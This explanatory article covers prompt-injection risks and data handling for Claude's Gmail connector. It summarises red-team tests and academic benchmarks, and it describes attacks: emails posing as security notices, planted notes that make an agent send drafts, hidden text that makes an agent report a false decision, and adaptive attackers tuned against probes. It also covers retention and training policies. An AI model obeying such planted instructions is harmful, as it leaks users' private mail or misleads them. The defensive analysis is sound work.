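The most favorable evidence for Auto mode comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The company tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's rival programming tool, that were public on 17 July 2026. It ran 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, 10 times each. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

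| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks (average) | 0.09% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated review | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

OpenAI updated its automated review soon after the test and has since released newer models, so the comparison between the companies is out of date.

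Without Auto mode, attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three Claude models. That left Auto mode almost nothing to stop. The test is good evidence that the models resist attacks of this kind, but it can't show how much protection Auto mode adds.

Zero successes in 720 attempts also don't prove that the true rate is zero. If every attempt were independent, the result would rule out a rate above roughly 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the test ran each scenario ten times, and runs of the same scenario resemble each other. If all ten always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the true rate could be as high as 4%. The right upper limit is somewhere between the two figures, and it applies only to attacks like the 72 in the test.

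Someone who tunes an attack to a current Claude model could do much better than Trajectory Labs did, because its attacks had been tuned to beat Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. When Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, retried 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models, those that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in that group, worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time.

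The setting also differed from Gmail, because Claude worked in Claude Code with browser tools that Trajectory Labs had built for the test. In some tasks the tools returned text, as the Gmail connector does, and in others Claude worked from screenshots. Nobody tested whether a message in a real inbox could make Claude forward private mail through the connector.

Willison quoted an Anthropic employee who wrote that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Less than three weeks later, Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80% of the time. The attack targeted programming work, so we can infer little from it about how often an attack by email would succeed, but it does show that the zero can't be treated as a general result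 for Auto mode.

### Results for newer models

Claude's resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. In a Gray Swan test in late 2025, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Anthropic said at the time that prompt injection was far from solved.

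Its system card from September 2026 gives results on a newer Gray Swan test, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks came from entrants in Gray Swan's contests, and Gray Swan chose the attacks that worked on many models. Each percentage is the chance that an attacker succeeded at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
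| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, so users should normally be safer than these figures suggest.

The part of the test closest to Gmail is tool use, in which the model calls tools and reads what they return. No tool-use attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, even with 15 attempts. Most successful attacks were on tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen, and the success rate there was 4.1%. This is a reason to have Claude handle email through the connector rather than by clicking through Gmail in a browser.

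But a fixed set of attacks soon becomes too easy. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's result after 15 attempts as 2.0% when the model came out. The September system card gave it as 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The model was the same, so the new attacks probably account for most of the rise.

Anthropic therefore also reports results for an automated attacker that learns. Gray Swan trained it on 40 programming scenarios using older Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. The table shows the results with and without probes, Anthropic's term for the software that screens what Claude reads for hidden instructions. Claude reasoned before answering in all these runs.

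| Model | Successful attempts, without probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, without probes | Scenarios broken at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best against the fixed attacks but worst against the adaptive one, which the cheaper Sonnet 5 resisted far better. A user therefore can't infer from a model's price or general ability how safely it handles a stranger's email.

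Anthropic considers this test deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they face, and repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. Both points apply less to email. Claude's Gmail connector is the same for everyone, so an attacker can practice on their own account, and sending the same person several emails is easy and not unusual.

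Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test included. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against attackers that adapt, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan test. Most of its remaining weakness was again in operating a computer through the screen. Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, came out on 9 November.

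### Tests of email agents

Academic researchers have tested agents on tasks much closer to Gmail, though mostly with older models and without the protections Anthropic adds to its apps. Several used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can connect to their own accounts.

*LivePI* (2026) tests agents against hidden instructions from several sources, including a Gmail inbox. In the email test, the user asks the agent to check the five latest emails and reply, and the attacker's message is disguised as a notice from a security team. Across all sources, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 10.7% of cases. This was the lowest rate among the five models listed in *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, on the score tracker Wizwand. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 29.6%. Opus 4.6 is several versions old, so current Claude models would probably do better.

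The attack in that test is harder to detect because the user's request is ordinary. Someone who asks an assistant to answer five emails has already authorized a reply to each sender, including the attacker.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes 100 tasks in which an agent encounters instructions that its user didn't write. In one, the user wants a draft saved on their computer, but a note among the files leads the agent to send it as an email. Claude's connector, which could previously draft emails but not send them, gained the ability to send them in August.

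In another task, hidden text in a document instructs the agent to report the opposite of the decision the document records. The agent gives the user the false decision in its summary and doesn't mention the instruction. The attack works without sending anything out of the account. A user who reads only the summary might act on it by canceling a contract or approving a payment.

The same study has 22 tasks in which nobody attacks the agent. The user asks it to send an email or upload a file through simulated Google tools, and the material happens to contain passwords. A safeguard that looks only for hidden instructions would miss these cases.

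*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) notes that most earlier benchmarks of this kind record only whether an attack succeeded. For email, the intermediate steps also matter. An agent that searches for private messages but fails to send them would be counted as safe by such a benchmark, even though it had already followed some of the attacker's instructions.

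*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) proposes a different design with two agents. One reads the mail but has no tools that can do harm, and passes on a summary in a fixed format. The other can send email but sees only that summary. The researchers based their test on 649 attacks that had worked on a single agent with both jobs. The design keeps a stranger's words away from the agent that can send, although a false statement could still reach that agent through the summary. In Claude's Gmail connector, the same model reads the thread and proposes the reply.

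### What each defense stops and misses

Anthropic trains Claude to ignore instructions in the material it reads. This training is the broadest defense, because it works in every mode and protects against false summaries. In the September tests, it was enough to stop every fixed attack on Fable 5.1's tool use. But it only lowers the odds that an attack succeeds and doesn't limit the damage if one does. Willison argues that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in security, since an attacker can keep trying until one of the remaining 5% works.

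A probe can check the result of a tool call for signs of an attack before Claude sees it. Anthropic says that in Claude Code the probe adds a warning if the text looks suspicious, then passes the text on. Anthropic uses such probes in many of its products, so they probably screen Gmail messages too. The probes cut the learning attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but that attacker still broke 18 of the 40 scenarios. Probes are likely to have the most trouble with text that resembles normal office mail, such as the email in one of the academic tasks that claims to delegate work to the agent and quotes an official-looking procedure.

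Auto mode's check doesn't receive the text that Claude has read, at least in Claude Code, so hidden instructions can't directly influence it. If the user asked for a summary of the inbox and Claude tries to forward a month of messages to an unknown address, the action clearly doesn't match the request. The check is weaker when the request is broad. "Answer my last five emails" covers a reply to the attacker if the attacker sent one of them, and that reply might reveal something that doesn't look sensitive, such as the week when the finance director is away. The check also normally doesn't cover sending tools set to "Always allow".

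Requiring approval lets the user see the recipient and content before Claude sends an email. This works best when the address is plainly wrong or the user never asked for an email. It works less well when an attacker poses as a supplier and Claude replies, or when private information is far down in a forwarded thread. People also pay less attention as approval requests pile up. Willison, quoted by VentureBeat, thinks it is unfair to tell people who aren't programmers to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Users can more easily ask themselves whether they requested the email and whether its recipient should have everything in it.

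Blocking the sending tools is the only one of these defenses that doesn't depend on the judgment of Claude, a classifier or the user, so it works no matter how persuasive the hidden text is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states, "An agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email." Blocking these tools makes most sense for inboxes that receive a lot of mail from strangers, such as a company's public contact address, and for people who handle confidential material.

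But it closes only one route. The user also has to think about shared and moved files, filters that might forward future mail, calendar invitations, other connectors and the browser.

Claude can still write drafts, and a stranger's text can influence them. Claude might add a detail that the stranger asked for, or a link that the user wouldn't have chosen, and the user would then send it by pressing Send. When the original message comes from someone unfamiliar, it is worth comparing the draft with that message and deleting anything the reply doesn't need.

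## What data is kept and who can see it

When Claude reads an email, Anthropic stores a copy of the text with the chat. The original stays in Gmail under Google's rules, and deleting one copy does not delete the other.

### Where one email ends up

Suppose Sam emails a user, "I'm having surgery on the 12th, so let's meet before then." The user asks Claude when Sam can meet. Claude opens the thread, quotes Sam's sentence in its answer, and then sends a colleague an email that mentions the surgery.

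| Copy | Where it is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's original email | The user's Gmail account | Until the user deletes it and Gmail empties the trash |
| The text Claude retrieved | Anthropic's servers, with the chat | Until the user deletes the chat, and up to 30 days more |
| Claude's answer | Anthropic's servers, in the chat | The same, or longer in the cases below |
| The email to the colleague | The user's Sent folder and the colleague's mailbox | Until each of them deletes it |

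Opening an email thread returns the whole conversation, so the minimum data that Anthropic says Claude retrieves can be much more than one sentence. Anthropic logs what each tool returns, so its logs can include messages that Claude never mentioned to the user.

Anthropic encrypts the data in storage and in transit. This protects it from someone who intercepts the connection or steals a disk, but Anthropic's systems still have to decrypt the text for Claude to read it. Anthropic also encrypts the Google access token and deletes it when the user disconnects the connector.

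Similarly, if a colleague removes the user's access to a document, its preview disappears from earlier chats, but the conversation about it remains.

A detail may also be saved in Claude's memory, a set of notes that Claude updates during conversations and uses in later ones. Since August 2026, users have been able to edit or delete each note under Settings, and Anthropic keeps topics such as health out of memory unless the user chooses to include them. A user who wants a detail gone may need to delete it from memory as well as delete the chat.

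### How long Anthropic keeps a chat

A chat stays in the user's account until the user deletes it. It then disappears from the chat history at once and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers individual plans, some data lasts longer:

| Situation | What Anthropic keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The user allows training | Chats without the user's identity attached | Up to 5 years |
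| An automated system flags a chat as breaking Anthropic's rules | What the user entered and what Claude answered | Up to 2 years |
| The same | The scores the system gave the chat | Up to 7 years |
| The user rates an answer or reports a bug | The data submitted with it | 5 years |

Anthropic can also keep chats for longer when the law requires it or to resolve a dispute. The periods for flagged chats and feedback are the same on Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

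Deleting a chat usually deletes the email text stored with it, but not always. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 privacy policy that data Claude retrieves from another service "becomes part of your Inputs", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. If Anthropic applies that definition to flagged chats, it could keep the emails Claude retrieved in them for two years.

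Under the same policy, Anthropic may give personal data to the authorities when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to comply with the law or prevent serious harm.

Anthropic's staff can read some chats. When a user allows training, Anthropic separates the chats from the user's ID before any review and limits access to a small number of people who work on training, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Anthropic also uses software to filter or obscure sensitive details. A chat separated from the user's ID can still contain Sam's name, so Sam's privacy depends on how well that software works.

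### When the same sentence can become training data

Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on data from the Gmail, Drive and Calendar connectors. But if users on individual plans allow training on their chats, Anthropic may train on text they paste in from an email or file, and on Claude's answers that contain details from one.

Sam's sentence is connector data in the thread that Claude retrieved, and Anthropic excludes it from training. When Claude repeats the sentence in its answer, that copy is part of the chat, and Anthropic may use it for training. If the user had copied the sentence from Gmail and pasted it into the message box, Anthropic could use that copy too.

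Anthropic's descriptions of the exception don't make clear which rule applies to the email Claude wrote to the colleague. Claude wrote the text, as it writes its answers, but put it in a tool call rather than in the conversation.

The exclusion protects the parts of a mailbox that Claude reads but doesn't repeat in its answer. If Claude searches forty emails and answers "Thursday at 3", almost nothing from them reaches the training data, but a detailed summary of all forty could put much of their important content there.

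Anthropic describes the training choice inconsistently. It says in its connector documentation that training on consumer data requires an explicit opt-in, but under its July policy it may train on users' chats unless they opt out. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail* that the training setting is on by default, and warned that any email information put into Claude could be used for training. The warning is too broad for text Claude only retrieves, but it is correct for pasted text and Claude's answers when training is on. Users can check their training choice in Claude's privacy settings.

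Turning training off stops Anthropic from using old and new chats in future training, but can't remove them from models already trained or in training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists two exceptions to the setting: Anthropic may use flagged chats to train the models that help its safety team detect abuse, and it may train on chats that users rate. A rating excludes raw connector data but includes the rest of the conversation, so a thumbs-up on Claude's answer would send Anthropic the sentence about Sam's surgery.

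Anthropic doesn't use Incognito chats, which stay out of the user's chat history, to improve Claude.

### What Google requires

Google sets rules for any company whose application reads Gmail or Drive. It lists AI summaries of email among the approved uses. It forbids selling the data or using it for advertising or to judge whether someone should get a loan. A company's employees may read a user's data only if the user has agreed to let them view specific messages or files, the law or a security investigation requires it, or the company has combined and anonymized the data for internal use.

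Companies must also encrypt the data, defend against prompt injection and promptly tell Google about any suspected break-in. Google can revoke access for companies that break the rules.

Google also forbids using the data to train AI models, except a model personalized for that one user. Google's *Application Use Cases* extends the ban to data "aggregated, anonymized, or derived" from a user's account. An answer that quotes Sam's email looks like derived data, yet Anthropic allows itself to train on such answers if the user has agreed. Anthropic may filter out the email details before training, or both companies may interpret "derived" more narrowly. Neither has publicly explained how the rules fit together, so for a user who wants to keep email details out of training, turning the setting off is safer than relying on Google's ban.

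The ban probably doesn't cover pasted text, because it applies to data that an application obtains through Google's interfaces, and the user copied this text by hand.

Another Google requirement, that applications ask for access at the moment they need it, is hard to reconcile with Auto mode. Google gives the example of having users confirm each use of a tool, but in Auto mode Claude can read and send email without that confirmation.

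### What organizations can see and restrict

On Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic doesn't train on chats unless the organization joins a data-sharing program or someone submits feedback. The organization is legally responsible for the data, so its policies apply to the chats.

Members of an organization's Claude account have less privacy than individual subscribers because their employer, as well as Anthropic, can access their chats. The Primary Owner, the highest role in the account, can export what members typed and what Claude answered. The audit logs cover the past 180 days and, according to Anthropic, leave out chat titles and contents.

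Enterprise plans also have the Compliance API, which lets security staff retrieve members' chats and uploaded files. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, transcripts from those two products include the content of connector tool calls, so they could contain emails Claude has read. An employee who connects a personal Gmail account to a work Claude account may therefore put private mail into the company's records.

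After a member deletes a chat, the interface still lists it with its deletion date, but Anthropic says the interface returns the messages without their content. Any copy that the security staff had already exported would remain.

**Sharing chats.** A shared chat is a snapshot that hides the raw data from connectors but shows Claude's answers, according to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*. Someone who opened the user's chat about Sam couldn't see the email thread but could read about the surgery in Claude's answers. People on individual plans can create links that anyone can open. In July 2026, some of these chats appeared in web search results, according to IANS's *Claude Share Feature Allowed Chats to Appear in Search Results* (2026). These users can review and withdraw their links under Settings, then Privacy.

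Team and Enterprise members can't create public links. By default they can share only with colleagues, though an administrator can let them invite specific outsiders. The organization can also turn off "Share chats that use connectors", which stops members from sharing those chats with anyone. This setting also covers every chat in a project that contains synced content, even chats that never used a connector.

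**Health data.** Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital or insurer generally needs a contract called a business associate agreement with any company that handles patient information on its behalf. Anthropic offers one to Enterprise customers. The Primary Owner accepts it in the organization's settings and can't reverse the change there, according to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*.

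The agreement doesn't cover the Gmail, Drive and Calendar connectors, even after an Owner turns them on. Anthropic tells organizations to process patient information only with covered features. Ordinary chat is covered, so a clinic with the agreement could paste a patient's message into a chat but shouldn't have Claude fetch it from Gmail. For individual users who allow training, a pasted message is less protected than one Claude fetches from Gmail.

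If an employee connects a work mailbox to a personal Claude Pro account, Anthropic's consumer terms apply to the company's email, and the employee alone decides whether to allow training. The company can't export those chats or see them through the Compliance API. The Enterprise block on outside Claude accounts prevents such connections. An employee who tries to make one sees a message that the corporate identity belongs to an Enterprise, and has to use the organization's account instead.

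### A shared Google account in Slack

Claude can normally open only what the person asking can open. One exception is Claude Tag, a beta product Anthropic launched in June 2026 for delegating work to Claude in Slack. An administrator can give Claude its own Google account there, and everyone in a channel where it is enabled can then use anything that account can access.

| | A member's own connector | The shared Google account |
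|---|---|---|
| What Claude can read | What that member can open | What the shared account can open |
| Who can ask Claude to use it | Only that member | Anyone in the channel |
| Whether Claude asks first | Yes, unless the member has saved a choice | No separate permission from each person |
| Who sees what Claude posts | Everyone in the channel | Everyone in the channel |

If an administrator connects Claude to their own Google account, a new employee could ask Claude in Slack about the administrator's salary discussions and get an answer. Anthropic therefore recommends a dedicated account, which has no access to anything until someone shares specific folders or calendars with it. Before signing in, the administrator also has to decide where the connector applies, because the first account added for a Google service becomes active in every channel as soon as Claude saves it.

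Claude uses a member's own connector only for that member's requests, but everyone in the channel can see the result. Members can choose to review every result before Claude posts it. Otherwise, an automated check holds back results that look sensitive, such as pay or medical details. Anthropic warns that the check can miss things and doesn't account for whether others in the channel have the same access as the member. Reviewing every result is safer for anything drawn from email.

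### The people who wrote the emails

Sam told one person about the surgery and probably doesn't know that Anthropic now has a copy of what Sam wrote. Sam didn't see Google's consent screen or choose Claude's privacy settings. The user made those decisions for Sam and everyone else who has written to that mailbox.

One reply is that people who send email have never controlled what happens to it. The recipient can forward it or let an assistant read it, and it passes through the servers of at least one email company. Having Claude find a meeting time in an email is similar. Training a model on the email is harder to defend this way, because Sam's words could help shape a model that millions of people use, and nobody can take them out afterward.

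Anthropic leaves it to the user to consider Sam's interests. Under the July policy for individual plans, users should make sure they have the authority to give Claude access and that doing so respects any duty of confidentiality. A lawyer or therapist might not have that authority, even over their own inbox. Anthropic also forbids sharing personal information in violation of privacy law, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic · Anthropic Usage Policy*. That rule could help Sam if the user misused Sam's information, but it doesn't require the user to tell Sam that Claude reads the mail.

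Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for people who don't use Claude, in which it acknowledges that it may process their data incidentally. Depending on where they live, they can ask for a copy of the data, ask Anthropic to delete it or object to its use. Where European or British data protection law applies, Anthropic has to respond within a month, or three months for complex requests. Anthropic warns that these rights are limited, especially for training data, and that it may refuse a request for a lawful reason. If the Claude user has a Team or Enterprise account through an employer, a non-user would normally have to send the request to that employer instead.

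These rights are hard to use. Sam would first have to learn that Claude had read the email, and Anthropic might then have to find one sentence in a stranger's chat. The user can do more for Sam with much less effort by turning off training, keeping confidential threads out of Claude and deleting the chat once the meeting is arranged.
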